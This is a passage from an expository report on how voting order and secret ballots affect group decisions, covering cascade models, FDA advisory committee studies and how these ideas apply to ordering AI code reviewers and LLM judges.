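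Urfalino and Costa also point out that a secret ballot doesn't hide how members voted when the result is unanimous. Diana Zuckerman's earlier study of six FDA drug committees found that 27 of 50 votes on approving or withdrawing drugs were unanimous. In Urfalino and Costa's own sample, from the same six committees, 17 of 38 votes were unanimous. A member could therefore expect their secret vote to be revealed about half the time. Open voting may have inflated these figures by encouraging members to conform, but Urfalino and Costa think most of the agreement was genuine.

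The objection is weaker when the pressure comes from colleagues, because a unanimous result exposes only people who voted with everyone else. If a lieutenant dissents, the others know only that someone disagreed, although on an eight-member panel that convicts by seven votes to one, they may still guess who it was from the discussion. The objection is stronger when the pressure comes from a drug company, which may want to punish a whole committee for a unanimous no.

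### Anonymous rounds in the Delphi method

In all these bodies, members know who is speaking in the discussion, even if they do not know how each person voted. The Delphi method makes the discussion anonymous as well. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s to collect forecasts from experts without having them meet.

A coordinator sends the same questions to each expert, who replies separately with an estimate and usually some reasons. The coordinator then sends everyone a summary of the answers, often the median and the range of the middle half, along with the main arguments but no names. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats for a few rounds. This is called controlled feedback because the experts learn one another's opinions only through the coordinator.

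Suppose seven engineers estimate how many hours it would take to restore a service after a failure, and answer 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 20. The median is 4. If the coordinator reports only the median, the engineer who said 20 may decide they were too pessimistic and drop to 8. If the coordinator also passes on that engineer's reason, that nobody has ever tested the backups, the other six may raise their estimates. The estimates converge in both cases, so convergence does not show that they have improved.

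Anonymity removes most of the pressure of rank, since the experts can't tell a junior engineer's argument from a director's. It does not prevent anchoring, because everyone sees the median before answering again. Only the first-round answers are independent, so a coordinator who wants to know how much the experts originally agreed has to keep them. The coordinator also has a lot of power over what the experts see, and the experts can't question one another directly. Experts may answer less carefully when their names never appear.

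### A jury's first ballot

Jurors have no formal ranks, but some are more confident or have more impressive jobs than others. Juries in the United States largely decide how to run their own discussions, and many take an early vote to see where they stand. If jurors vote aloud in turn, the later ones hear the earlier answers before giving their own. If they vote on slips of paper and the foreperson reads out only the totals, they can vote without having to defend their answers in front of the others.

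The film *12 Angry Men* (1957) gives a fictional example of this difference. In a show of hands, eleven jurors vote to convict, some of them raising their hands late, and one votes to acquit. He then asks the other eleven to vote again by secret written ballot while he abstains, and one ballot comes back "not guilty", revealing a doubt that the show of hands had concealed.

An early vote can also do harm. Psychologists call a jury "verdict-driven" if it votes early and then argues as two camps, and "evidence-driven" if it works through the evidence before anyone takes a side. Jurors who have declared a verdict aloud may be embarrassed to change their minds. A secret first ballot reduces this risk, since a juror can abandon a position that nobody knew they held. But everyone still learns the count, and a juror who is outvoted eleven to one may give up before explaining their doubt.

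If a jury must be unanimous, a lone dissenter cannot stay hidden for long. The other eleven jurors have to hear the dissenter's reasons in order to answer them or be persuaded by them, so secrecy can cover the first ballot but not the rest of the discussion. A court-martial can convict over the objections of a quarter of its members without ever learning who they were.

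## What mathematical models say about who should vote first

The courts and committees that fixed a voting order, or hid their votes, had no way to measure how much this improved their verdicts. Economists have tried to calculate it using models in which each voter has some private evidence, sees some or none of the earlier votes, and then votes. They can then compute the chance of a correct verdict under each order.

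The models start from the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. If every member is right with the same probability, that probability is above one half, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For example, if each reviewer of a code change is right 70% of the time, a majority of three blind reviewers is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. This probability rises to 0.837 with five reviewers and 0.922 with eleven.

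The theorem requires members to vote on their own evidence. Once they can see earlier votes, they often have good reason not to.

### How a cascade starts

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch modeled what happens when people make decisions one after another. The economist Abhijit Banerjee developed a similar model independently at about the same time.

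Suppose a change is as likely to be sound as flawed, and reviewers judge it one after another. Each reviewer's reading of the change, which economists call a signal, points to "sound" or "flawed" and is right 70% of the time. Reviewers see all the earlier votes but not the readings behind them, and they vote for whichever answer seems more likely.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply in odds. A reading of "sound" has probability 0.7 when the change is sound and 0.3 when it is flawed, so it multiplies the odds that the change is sound by 7/3, while a reading of "flawed" multiplies them by 3/7.

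1. The first reviewer starts from odds of 1:1 and votes with their own reading. Say they approve. Everyone can infer that they read the change as sound, and the odds rise to 7:3.
2. If the second reviewer also reads the change as sound, the odds become 49:9 and they approve. If they read it as flawed, the odds return to 1:1. Assume for now that a reviewer in a tie follows their own reading, so that this vote also reveals what they saw.
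3. After two approvals, the third reviewer starts from 49:9, or about 84%. Even a reading of "flawed" lowers the odds only to 7:3. The third reviewer therefore approves whatever they read.
4. That third approval reveals nothing, so the fourth reviewer also starts from 49:9 and also approves. A hundred approvals in a row would contain the evidence of two.

The first two reviewers are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, their votes cancel, and the next two reviewers start over. The cascade is therefore correct with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025), in *Observational Learning with a Budget*, report the same result, rounded to 0.84, from a more general version of the model.

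In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, tied reviewers instead toss a coin, which makes the second vote less informative. This rule lowers the chance of a correct cascade by nine percentage points, to 75.3% under their formula.

Copying earlier votes makes sense for each reviewer because it raises their chance of being right from 70% to 84.5%. But even an endless series of reviewers who see the votes before theirs is barely more reliable than five who vote without seeing one another's votes.

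A cascade is also fragile. The odds stay at 49:9 however many approvals follow, so one new piece of public evidence as strong as a single reading can lower them to 7:3. The next reviewer who reads the change as flawed is then free to reject it. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the problem arises because reviewers see earlier votes but not the readings behind them. If they could see every earlier reading, enough contrary readings would eventually overturn a mistake.

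Their example of a cascade is a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper. Acceptance ends the process, so only rejections can build up. In a review chain that sends a change back at its first rejection, later reviewers instead see only approvals.

### Three reviewers of different ability

When reviewers have the same ability, it doesn't matter which of them goes first. Now suppose three reviewers are right 60%, 70% and r of the time, where r is the highest. They know one another's accuracy, their errors are independent, and the majority decides. As before, each votes for the more likely answer, or follows their own reading if the answers are equally likely.

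When r = 0.8, a reading from the 60% reviewer shifts the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, one from the 70% reviewer by 2.33, and one from the 80% reviewer by 4. In senior-first order, the 80% reviewer votes first, based on their own reading. The 70% reviewer's reading is too weak to outweigh that vote, so they copy it, which settles the majority. The verdict is therefore right 80% of the time.

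In junior-first order, the 60% reviewer votes first. The 70% reviewer has stronger evidence, so they also vote on their own reading. Both are right with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. They disagree with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46, and then the 80% reviewer decides. The probability of a correct decision is 0.42 + 0.46 × 0.8 = 0.788, slightly lower than in senior-first order.

With r = 0.75, the result is reversed. Senior-first order gives 0.75, and junior-first order gives 0.42 + 0.46 × 0.75 = 0.765.

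| Order of voting | r = 0.80 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| r, 0.7, 0.6 (senior-first) | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 0.6, 0.7, r (junior-first) | 0.788 | 0.765 |
| 0.7, 0.6, r | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.7, r, 0.6 | 0.800 | 0.765 |
| 0.6, r, 0.7 | 0.800 | 0.765 |
| All at once, blind | 0.788 | 0.765 |

The reversal happens where the strongest reviewer's evidence exactly balances that of the other two combined. If their accuracies are p and q, this means r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q), which Alpern and Chen rearrange as

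r = pq / (1 − p − q + 2pq).

For p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, the threshold is 0.42/0.54 = 0.778. If the strongest reviewer's accuracy is above this, the group does best to follow that reviewer even when both others disagree. If it is lower, the other two should prevail when they agree with each other, but senior-first order keeps them from voicing their disagreement. The same formula gives the accuracy a newcomer would need to break the earlier cascade. With p = q = 0.7 the threshold is 0.845, so only a reviewer more accurate than that would reject a change after two informative approvals.

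The worst order in the table is 0.7, 0.6, r. The 60% reviewer copies the 70% reviewer, and together they outvote the strongest reviewer, whose vote never changes the result. This order is junior-first with the two weaker reviewers swapped, so someone who misjudged which of them was better could easily choose it by mistake.

Putting the strongest reviewer second gives the best result in both columns. Alpern and Chen prove that when each reading is yes or no, this is the only position that always produces the verdict someone with all three readings would choose. The first reviewer has nobody to copy, and the strongest has no reason to copy a weaker one, so both votes reveal their readings. If they disagree, the last reviewer can weigh all three readings before casting the deciding vote.

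Blind voting does worse than the best order at r = 0.8 only because a majority vote gives the 60% and 80% reviewers equal weight. A chair who weighted blind votes by accuracy would get 0.800 and 0.765, the same as the best order. Blind votes would also give a more accurate record of what each reviewer thought. In senior-first order, every verdict in this example is unanimous, even though it depends entirely on the senior reviewer's reading.

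### When every reviewer must approve

Many review chains require every reviewer to approve a change. This example uses just the 70% and 80% reviewers and again assumes that half of all changes are sound. If the 80% reviewer goes first, the other copies any approval, and the chain passes 80% of sound changes and 20% of flawed ones. If the 70% reviewer goes first, both vote on their own readings, and the chain passes 56% of sound changes and 6% of flawed ones. Blind review gives the same figures as putting the 70% reviewer first.

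If both kinds of mistake count equally, the stronger reviewer should go first, because the chain is then right 80% of the time instead of 75%. Alpern and Chen prove a similar result for voters with more finely graded evidence. In their example, a patient who will have an operation only if two doctors recommend it should see the better doctor first. These models define reliability as the share of correct verdicts, which is the wrong target when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. For example, a company whose payment software might charge customers twice may be willing to send back many good changes to stop most of the flawed ones.

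### Voters with weak and strong evidence

Yes-or-no signals leave out how sure a voter is. In Alpern and Chen's main model, each voter receives a signal s between −1 and 1. Positive signals favour answer A, negative ones favour B, and a signal near zero is weak evidence either way. Voters also have an ability a between 0 and 1. The probability density of a signal is (1 + as)/2 if A is true and (1 − as)/2 if B is true. A voter who starts with no preference and sees s therefore believes A with probability (1 + as)/2. The sign of the signal matches the true answer with probability 1/2 + a/4, so even voters with the highest ability are right only 75% of the time on their own.

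Earlier votes change how strong a signal someone needs to vote for A. A voter of ability a who believes A with probability θ before looking at their own signal s votes for A when s is above (1 − 2θ)/a. After a vote for A from someone of ability 0.6, θ is 0.65. If the next voter has ability 0.9, they will still vote for B when their signal is below −1/3, but a voter of ability 0.3 or less will copy the earlier vote whatever their signal.

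For three voters of different abilities and two equally likely answers, Alpern and Chen prove that the most reliable voting order is always median ability first, then highest, then lowest. If the ablest voter goes last, the other two may already have settled the result. Going second is also better for the ablest voter than going first. For example, a voter with ability 0.9 might see a signal of −0.01, which is almost no evidence. If they go first, they vote for B, and two much weaker voters copy them. If they go second, they can use the earlier vote to break the near-tie. The median voter goes first because their signal is better than the weakest voter's.

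If voters have abilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the model's formulas imply that the group is right 75.0% of the time with the best order, 73.8% with senior-first order, 72.0% with simultaneous voting and 70.2% with junior-first order. Junior-first order does worse than the most able voter deciding alone, who would be right 72.5% of the time.

In this model, senior-first order beats junior-first order whenever three voters differ in ability. This result differs from the earlier example with r = 0.75 because voters here have graded evidence. A voter whose own signal is strong enough can overrule a more senior colleague, so senior-first order suppresses less information. Junior-first order still has its main flaw, which is that the weaker voters may decide the matter before the strongest one votes.

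Simultaneous voting is more accurate when voters have similar abilities. Alpern and Chen show that this always holds if each voter's ability is at least 6/7 of the next higher one. Sequential voting in the best order is more accurate if each ability is at least 4/3 of the next lower one. Between these conditions, the result depends on the exact abilities. With abilities of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, simultaneous voting is correct 70.1% of the time and the best sequential order 69.3%, so hiding votes helps only slightly here, even though the voters are nearly equal. The model assumes that nobody feels pressure to conform.

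There is no proof for larger groups, but simulations give similar results. For five voters with abilities from 0.1 to 0.9, the best order Alpern and Chen found started with the median voter, followed by the second strongest, the strongest, the second weakest and the weakest. This order produced the right decision 77.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for senior-first order, 71.5% for junior-first order and 64.2% for the worst order, which left the two strongest voters until last.

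Alpern and Chen also consider voters who reveal their signals along with their votes, and conclude that senior-first order is then best for any odd number of voters. This is doubtful. With three voters, the last one's evidence affects the verdict only if the first two disagree, and they disagree more often when the stronger of them goes second. In the yes-or-no example with r = 0.75 and every reading revealed, senior-first order is still right only 75% of the time, because the 70% reviewer sides with the strongest, which decides the verdict. Putting the strongest reviewer second still gives 76.5%. If a chair waits for all the signals and weighs them together, the order makes no difference.

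### Experts who want to look well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, replace the majority vote with a decision-maker who listens to each expert in turn and weighs their advice. The experts care about their reputations rather than the decision, because everyone will eventually learn the truth and compare it with what they said.

An expert who is concerned about their reputation says whatever is most likely to prove right. If the evidence so far strongly favours approval, one contrary reading is probably a mistake, and reporting it would put the expert's reputation at risk. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that an expert who is right with probability r reveals their reading only while the shared belief that approval is correct lies between 1 − r and r. For example, an expert who is right 70% of the time reveals their reading while that belief is between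 30% and 70%. Outside that range, they agree with whichever option the shared belief favours.

Junior-first order has an advantage because weaker experts can speak while opinion is still balanced. But if several juniors agree, they can silence someone more senior. With three experts, junior-first order gives the decision-maker the most information if the strongest expert outweighs the other two together. Otherwise, the expert of median ability should speak first, then the strongest, then the weakest, as in Alpern and Chen's model.

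With four experts, junior-first order can lead to a wrong decision that another order would avoid. Ottaviani and Sørensen give an example with accuracies of about 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5% and 83.3%. Suppose the three weaker experts read a change as sound and the strongest reads it as flawed. The combined evidence of the three outweighs the strongest expert's by about 8.3 to 5. In junior-first order, the two weakest approve and bring the odds that the change is sound to 3:1. The third expert's evidence is worth only 2.8, so they would approve however they read the change, and the decision-maker learns nothing from their approval. The strongest expert then objects with evidence worth 5, which outweighs the 3 from the first two, and the change is rejected.

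If the strongest expert speaks third instead, the objection lowers the odds to 3:5. The 73.5% expert can now give an informative opinion, which tips the decision back to approval. Based on this case, Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that experts speak from junior to senior, except that any who might have to echo the others speak at the end.

For some groups of five experts, no fixed order can solve the problem. If the experts are nearly equally accurate, any two of them outweigh any one. Once the first two agree, each of the other three will vote with them, even if all three have evidence to the contrary. Making one expert more accurate can make the decision worse, because others may follow that expert even when their own combined evidence is worth more.

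When one answer is likelier from the start, letting experts hear each other can help. Suppose three in four changes are sound, and two reviewers, whose readings are right 70% and 80% of the time, each report the verdict they think more likely. The 70% reviewer's reading shifts the odds by a factor of 2.33 (70/30), which is too little to overturn starting odds of 3:1 that a change is sound. If they don't hear the other verdict, they therefore approve everything, and the decision-maker can use only the 80% reviewer's verdict, which is right 80% of the time. But if the 80% reviewer speaks first and rejects the change, the odds fall to 3:4, so the 70% reviewer's verdict now depends on their own reading. This raises the decision-maker's overall accuracy to 84.5%.

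Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that when opinion starts out lopsided, it may be best to let a few people speak openly and switch to simultaneous reports once opinion is nearly balanced. Another solution is to ask both reviewers which way their own evidence points instead of which verdict is likelier. The decision-maker then gets the same 84.5% from blind reports.

In one model, experts who know how good they are can do better when they give their opinions in sequence than when they give them at the same time. Experts who know they are weak will often copy the previous opinion, so a contradiction is more likely to come from a strong expert. The decision-maker can then give dissent more weight than agreement.

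### Voters who care about the result

A voter may care more about whether the group is right than about being right themselves. Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, show that such voters need not copy one another.

A vote is pivotal when it changes the result, which on a panel of five happens only when the other four split two against two. A voter who cares only about the result should therefore choose as if the others had split that way. If all five are equally accurate, the two votes on each side cancel out, and the voter should rely on their own reading. Seeing two approvals before voting does not change this, because the vote will matter only if the remaining two voters reject.

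Dekel and Piccione prove that when voters are alike and all use the same strategy, any pattern of informative voting that is stable in a simultaneous vote is also stable in every sequential order. A pattern is stable if no voter can improve the result by changing only their own vote. Suppose five reviewers are each right 70% of the time. If they vote one after another, each for the answer that seems more likely, the majority is right 81.9% of the time. If they care only about the result and stick to their own readings, the majority is right 83.7% of the time, the same as in a blind vote. The theorem doesn't guarantee that people will vote this way, because cascades can also be stable.

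When voters differ in ability, it matters who cast which vote. Dekel and Piccione state that with yes-or-no signals the better-informed voters should go earlier, though they omit the details of the proof. The three reviewers with r = 0.75 show why. In senior-first order, a 70% reviewer who wants to be personally right copies the strongest, and the verdict is right 75% of the time. A 70% reviewer who cares about the verdict votes against the strongest when their readings differ, even though the strongest is probably right. This leaves the decision to the 60% reviewer, who knows the other two readings and can decide using all three. The verdict is then right 76.5% of the time.

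Senior-first order is therefore much more dangerous when juniors want to be seen to be right than when they want the group to be right. Dekel and Piccione say that Ottaviani and Sørensen found the opposite order to be best, but they were citing a 1998 version of the paper. The published version shows that junior-first order is best only in some cases. Dekel and Piccione also qualify their own result, saying that it is easy to construct examples in which the best-informed voter should not go first.

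If everyone must approve, the order makes essentially no difference to voters who care about the result. A vote matters only if all the others approve, so each person votes as if they knew all the others had approved. By contrast, the two doctors in Alpern and Chen's model each want to give the right advice, so they do better when the senior doctor goes first. Telling reviewers what to aim for can matter as much as the order they go in.

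### Making the first few reviewers decide alone

A designer can also prevent an early cascade without hiding every vote. *Optimizing Information in the Herd* (Sgroi, 2002) studies what happens when a planner forces some people, called "guinea pigs" in the subtitle, to decide before they can learn from the rest. Their choices reveal information that would otherwise be lost, and everyone who decides later can use it.

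When the 70% reviewers from the cascade example all vote one after another, they end up in a correct cascade 84.5% of the time. If five of them vote blind first, and the rest see those five votes and then continue one after another, this rises to 90.1%. A 5–0 or 4–1 split among the five starts a cascade immediately, but after a 3–2 split the next reviewers still have some influence.

The guinea pigs are worse off, because each is right only 70% of the time and could have done better by waiting. Sgroi also considers a company that uses promotions to get some customers to try its product early, which can benefit the company whether or not the product is good. Early reviewers in a review chain lose nothing personally by working alone, but each has to read the whole change without help, and whoever runs the chain must pay for all those readings.

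### Which assumptions fit AI reviewers

All these mathematical models assume that reviewers know one another's accuracy. Developers can estimate an AI model's accuracy by running it on code changes with known flaws, though courts cannot test judges this way. But an AI model that is right 80% of the time on payment code may be right only 60% of the time on code that draws a web page, so the best order could differ from one change to the next. Later reviewers must also use the accuracy figures correctly. In the order 0.7, 0.6, r, the last reviewer should realise that the second vote is a copy of the first, but a language model that reads two approvals might count both as independent evidence.

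Honest voting here means giving the answer that seems likelier after considering everything, including earlier votes. An LLM judge told by a developer to return the most probable verdict comes close to this if it weighs the evidence sensibly. It has no reputation to protect, but training that rewards it for matching the correct answer could have a similar effect to Ottaviani and Sørensen's job market. The developer can instead ask, for example, for only what the model found in the code itself, though this may not work perfectly if the earlier verdict is still in the model's context.

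The assumption of independent errors is the hardest to defend. If the 60% and 70% reviewers make unrelated mistakes, their agreement favors their answer by 3.5:1. If their mistakes overlap as much as possible, both are right 60% of the time and both are wrong 30% of the time, so their agreement favors their answer by only 2:1. A third reviewer with independent errors would then need 67% accuracy, instead of 78%, to outweigh them. A designer who uses the threshold formula without checking for shared errors will give two similar models too much power over a different one.

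Most of the models also leave out the reasons for a vote. A vote in the cascade model is only a yes or no, and Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that experts cannot prove what they claim. These assumptions suit an AI judge scoring an essay's style better than one looking for bugs. A reviewer who finds that a payment can go through twice can name the line of code and give a test that reproduces the problem. The next reviewer can run that test, and if it fails, earlier approvals should not matter, however many there were. An approval is much harder to back up, because a note that the retry logic looks correct does not show what the reviewer failed to check.

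## What the records of real committees show

To test whether people vote as the mathematical models assume, researchers need a body that has used more than one voting procedure on similar questions and recorded every vote. The FDA's advisory committees come close, since their transcripts cover the years before and after they switched from voting in turn to voting all at once in 2007.

When FDA committee members voted in turn, they went in seating order, not by seniority. The chair and the committee's executive secretary decided who sat where. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) found no link between members' places in the order and their education or their status as regular or temporary members. Some members disliked going first. At a 1999 meeting on whether to approve Vioxx as a painkiller, the chair asked a Dr. Katona to open the voting, and Katona replied, "I was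 hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

### Fewer unanimous votes

Newham and Midjord collected 10,466 votes from 1996 to 2014 on 813 questions about drugs. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and on 29% when they voted all at once. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* (Markou and Chan, 2025) covers 1,091 questions about drugs and medical devices from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. It found a similar difference, with about 45% of votes unanimous when members voted in turn and 26% when they voted all at once. After adjustment for differences in the products, questions and members, the rates were 44.5% and 32.1%.

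Unanimity matters because the FDA, which does not have to take its committees' advice, takes it more often when all the members agree. Markou and Chan report that it follows 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of majority ones. If some members agreed only because they had heard the others, the FDA was giving their agreement too much weight.

However, a single dissenter ends unanimity, so these figures make the change in voting look larger than it was. In Newham and Midjord's data, the average majority shrank only from 87% to 84%. With about 13 voters per question, that is roughly two extra dissenters on each panel that would otherwise have been unanimous.

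The fall in unanimity also does not prove herding. Members who vote in turn may agree because the evidence is clear, because the discussion persuaded them, or because later voters followed earlier ones.

### How the switch identifies herding

Newham and Midjord tried to separate these causes with a structural model, a set of equations for how each member decides. They looked for the values in these equations that made the recorded votes most probable. In the model, each member has a private signal about the right answer, much like the voters in Alpern and Chen's model. Some members vote on their signal alone, while the others, called herd types, also take account of the votes they have heard.

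The model has four main unknowns: how accurate the signals are, how likely "yes" is to be right before anyone looks at the evidence, how sure members must be before they vote yes, and what share of members are herd types. The votes after 2007 help to estimate the first three, because everyone voted at once and members could not agree by copying each other.

The estimated share of herd types comes from the exact order of votes before 2007. If ten members ignored one another and split seven to three, the three "no" votes could fall anywhere in the order. If later members followed earlier ones, the votes would tend to come in runs, and a "no" after six straight "yes" votes would be rarer than a "no" at the start.

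Newham and Midjord estimate that 48% of members were herd types, willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed strongly enough the other way. But only about 9% of votes cast in turn were herd votes, meaning the member would have voted differently if they had ignored the earlier votes. Herd votes were much less common than herd types because earlier votes usually agreed with a member's own evidence or were too weak to outweigh it. In their model, the chance that a member's own evidence was misleading was only 20%.

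On a panel of 13, 9% is about one vote. In Newham and Midjord's simulations, herding of that size raised the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25% when "yes" and "no" started out equally likely, and from 28.5% to 42.6% when "yes" started out 80% likely. Herding on this scale could therefore produce most of the difference in the real records.

Temporary members were more likely than regular members to be herd types (55% versus 38%). This makes sense, since the model's estimates also show that regular members had the most accurate information. Patient representatives had less accurate information than regular members, yet they seemed the least likely to follow earlier votes, at 32%. That estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that members' roles matter as well as their knowledge. A patient representative may feel obliged to speak for patients whatever the specialists say.

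A simpler comparison gives weaker support for herding. Members were 6.3 percentage points more likely to vote the same way as the person before them when they voted in turn. If herding were the cause, the effect should grow with each seat, as members hear more votes. It grew by about 0.4 points per seat, but this estimate is only weakly significant. A similar estimate for voting with the majority so far is not significant. The 9% figure therefore depends a good deal on the model's assumptions.

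Newham and Midjord also used the model to calculate how often each procedure would lead to the right assessment of a drug, and simultaneous voting did better. Their conference poster explains that members who voted in turn sometimes herded towards the right answer and sometimes towards the wrong one, and that the rare wrong herds made sequential voting less accurate overall. The loss of accuracy was greater when members' information was poor, and when herd types treated each earlier vote as an independent opinion rather than a possible copy. Newham and Midjord did not compare these calculations with what later happened to the drugs.

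### Better discussions before the vote

Markou and Chan think the new rule mainly changed the discussion before the vote. When members voted in turn, they explained their votes, so anyone who had said little in the discussion could still expect to learn from colleagues during the voting. Under simultaneous voting, the discussion was the last chance to learn from colleagues before voting. Members knew before the meeting which rule applied, so they could adjust how hard they worked in the discussion.

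To test this, Markou and Chan measured how widely each discussion ranged. They used software that places words in a 100-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together, and calculated how far the words in each transcript spread out. A meeting that covered only heart attacks would have a smaller spread than one that also covered dosing, trial design and whether patients would keep taking the drug. The average spread along each dimension rose by about 3.3% after the switch.

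Members' behaviour also changed in ways that fit this account. The share of questions that members addressed to a colleague by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. Speaking time became more evenly divided, and members differed less in how confident their language sounded.

Wider discussions were associated with fewer unanimous votes. When Markou and Chan included the spread of the discussion in their model, it accounted for 52.5% of the switch's effect on unanimity. The remaining effect was no longer statistically significant.

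This challenges the herding account because members could have voted honestly before 2007 and still agreed too often. If a narrow discussion leaves everyone thinking about the same two trials, they may reach the same conclusion without copying anyone. In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan says that voting in turn seems to reduce the effort members make, rather than lead them to follow one another's votes. Members would then be slacking like the inspectors who double-checked a robot's work, but because they expect to hear other verdicts later.

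But herding could still explain a large part of the fall in unanimity. The effect that remains after accounting for discussion is −0.247 in log-odds, the scale of the statistical model, with a standard error of 0.230. The 95% confidence interval, about −0.70 to +0.20, includes zero but also includes effects larger than the original estimate of −0.528.

The difficulty of the case could also explain the link between discussion and unanimity. A drug with mixed trial results gives a committee more to talk about and more to disagree about. The FDA imposed the voting rule on every committee, but nobody assigned how broad each discussion would be. Markou and Chan adjust for many features of the product and the committee, but they cannot measure everything that makes a case hard. The spread of words is also only a rough measure of useful information, since a discussion that wanders off the subject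 would score high too.

A committee could separate the two explanations by telling members that they will vote in turn, then having them all vote at once after the discussion. Members would prepare as they do for voting in turn but have no earlier votes to copy. If they still agreed as often as committees that voted in turn, herding would not be the main cause.

In a review chain where each AI model reads a code change alone and returns a verdict, there is no discussion for a better voting rule to improve. Hiding earlier verdicts could still prevent copying, but developers should not expect the full benefit that Markou and Chan attribute to the FDA's switch.

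### What happened to the drugs

Markou and Chan also checked whether the committees' advice improved. They followed 215 new drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. They looked for drugs that were withdrawn from the market because they were unsafe or did not work, and for drugs that received a new or stronger boxed warning, the most serious safety warning the FDA requires on a drug's label.

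| What happened after approval | Committee voted in turn | Committee voted all at once |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn or discontinued | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| First boxed warning, among drugs approved without one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |
| Stronger boxed warning, among drugs approved with one | 6 of 27 (22.2%) | 14 of 77 (18.2%) |

All three rates fell, but the withdrawals are too few to show much. If the switch had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of simultaneous voting about one time in ten.

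The drugs in the first column had also been on sale for longer, which gave problems more time to appear. Markou and Chan adjusted for this with a model that compares the risk of each event over time. Only the fall in first boxed warnings remained statistically significant. The estimate for stronger warnings pointed towards a higher risk after the switch but was very uncertain. The estimated 94% fall in first warnings is hard to take literally because it comes from 20 warnings and a model with more than a dozen other variables.

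Part of the fall in first warnings may reflect earlier labelling. Before the switch, 39% of the drugs in the table had a boxed warning at approval, compared with 53% after it. If the FDA had started putting warnings on more of the risky drugs at approval, fewer of the remaining drugs would need one later. Markou and Chan would count this as an improvement if the committees had spotted the risks, but the FDA could also have become more cautious on its own after the controversy over Vioxx. Counting new and stronger warnings together avoids this problem, and the rate still falls by about half, from 29% to 14%. These rates are not adjusted for time on the market.

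Markou and Chan found no sign that the committees avoided bad drugs simply by rejecting more drugs overall. Committees recommended 67% of new drugs before the switch and 72% after it. In Newham and Midjord's larger set of questions, however, "yes" votes fell from 66% to 61%, which is weak evidence of stricter voting. Neither study can show how many good drugs the committees turned down, because those drugs rarely reached the market.

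### What else changed in 2007

Every committee switched on the same day, so Markou and Chan had no comparison group that kept the old rule. Anything else that changed around that time could explain some of the results.

The most obvious candidate is a reform of the FDA's conflict-of-interest rules. Urfalino and Costa note that, at about the same time, the agency lowered the limit on members' income from drug companies and restricted the number of exceptions it could grant. Committees with fewer ties to the industry might be more willing to vote against a drug. Markou and Chan adjusted for the total value of members' conflicts. They also found that committees with more conflicts had wider discussions, perhaps because members with industry ties tend to have relevant expertise, so tighter rules alone should have made discussions narrower.

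Markou and Chan's results also held when they looked only at the three years on either side of the switch, when they compared meetings with the same chair, and when they looked only at committees where at least three-quarters of members had served under both rules. These checks make a slow drift or a change in membership a less likely explanation, but they do not rule out another change that affected all the committees in 2007.

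Besides hiding votes, the voting reform stopped members from attaching conditions to them, so some who would once have given a qualified "yes" may have chosen "no". That would reduce unanimity without any change in copying or discussion.

### Late speakers in the minority

Another study of FDA records found that members who spoke later in the discussion were more likely to end up in the minority, which simple herding would not predict. Broniatowski and Magee (2013), in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?*, examined meetings with split votes held by the panel on heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005. When the panel voted in turn, later voters were also more likely to be in the minority, though this effect was weaker.

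If members simply followed earlier votes, the opposite should happen. The last of ten voters should be the most likely to join the majority, because that voter has heard the other nine votes. In the cascade example with the 70% reviewers, every dissenting vote comes before the cascade starts.

The effect of speaking order also appeared at meetings where the panel voted simultaneously, so members had no earlier votes to follow. At least one panel therefore used simultaneous voting before 2007, but Markou and Chan treat all meetings before August 2007 as sequential. If they misclassified a few, the effect of the switch to simultaneous voting would probably look smaller than it was.

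The research began with Broniatowski's doctoral thesis, *A Method for Analysis of Expert Committee Decision-Making* (2010), which suggests that early speakers frame the discussion by raising the topics that others take up, and that late speakers find it harder to interest anyone in theirs. He used software to trace which members introduced topics and which followed. Among members who took up other people's topics but had nobody take up theirs, 39% voted with the minority, compared with 21% of the rest.

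If framing is the cause, simultaneous voting does not remove early speakers' influence, because they have already shaped what the panel is voting about. Broniatowski told MIT News (*New paper examines how seating of FDA advisory committee members might impact their votes*, 2013) that someone has to speak first, and that committees would do better to understand this influence and use it well than to try to eliminate it.

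The evidence for framing is limited. The thesis covers 17 split votes on a single panel, and the pattern was clear only in the ten meetings where the panel rejected the device. The chair chose the order of questioning and may have left members with unusual views or specialties until last. The thesis also excludes unanimous votes, so it misses any meeting where early speakers or voters won everyone over.

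Members who speak late do not necessarily speak less. Broniatowski found no difference in speaking time between majority and minority voters. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* covers 49 meetings from 2011 to 2016, when panels voted simultaneously. It found that members who spoke more were more likely to vote against the majority. They may have spoken more because they disagreed and had more to explain.

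## Experiments in which people see an earlier opinion

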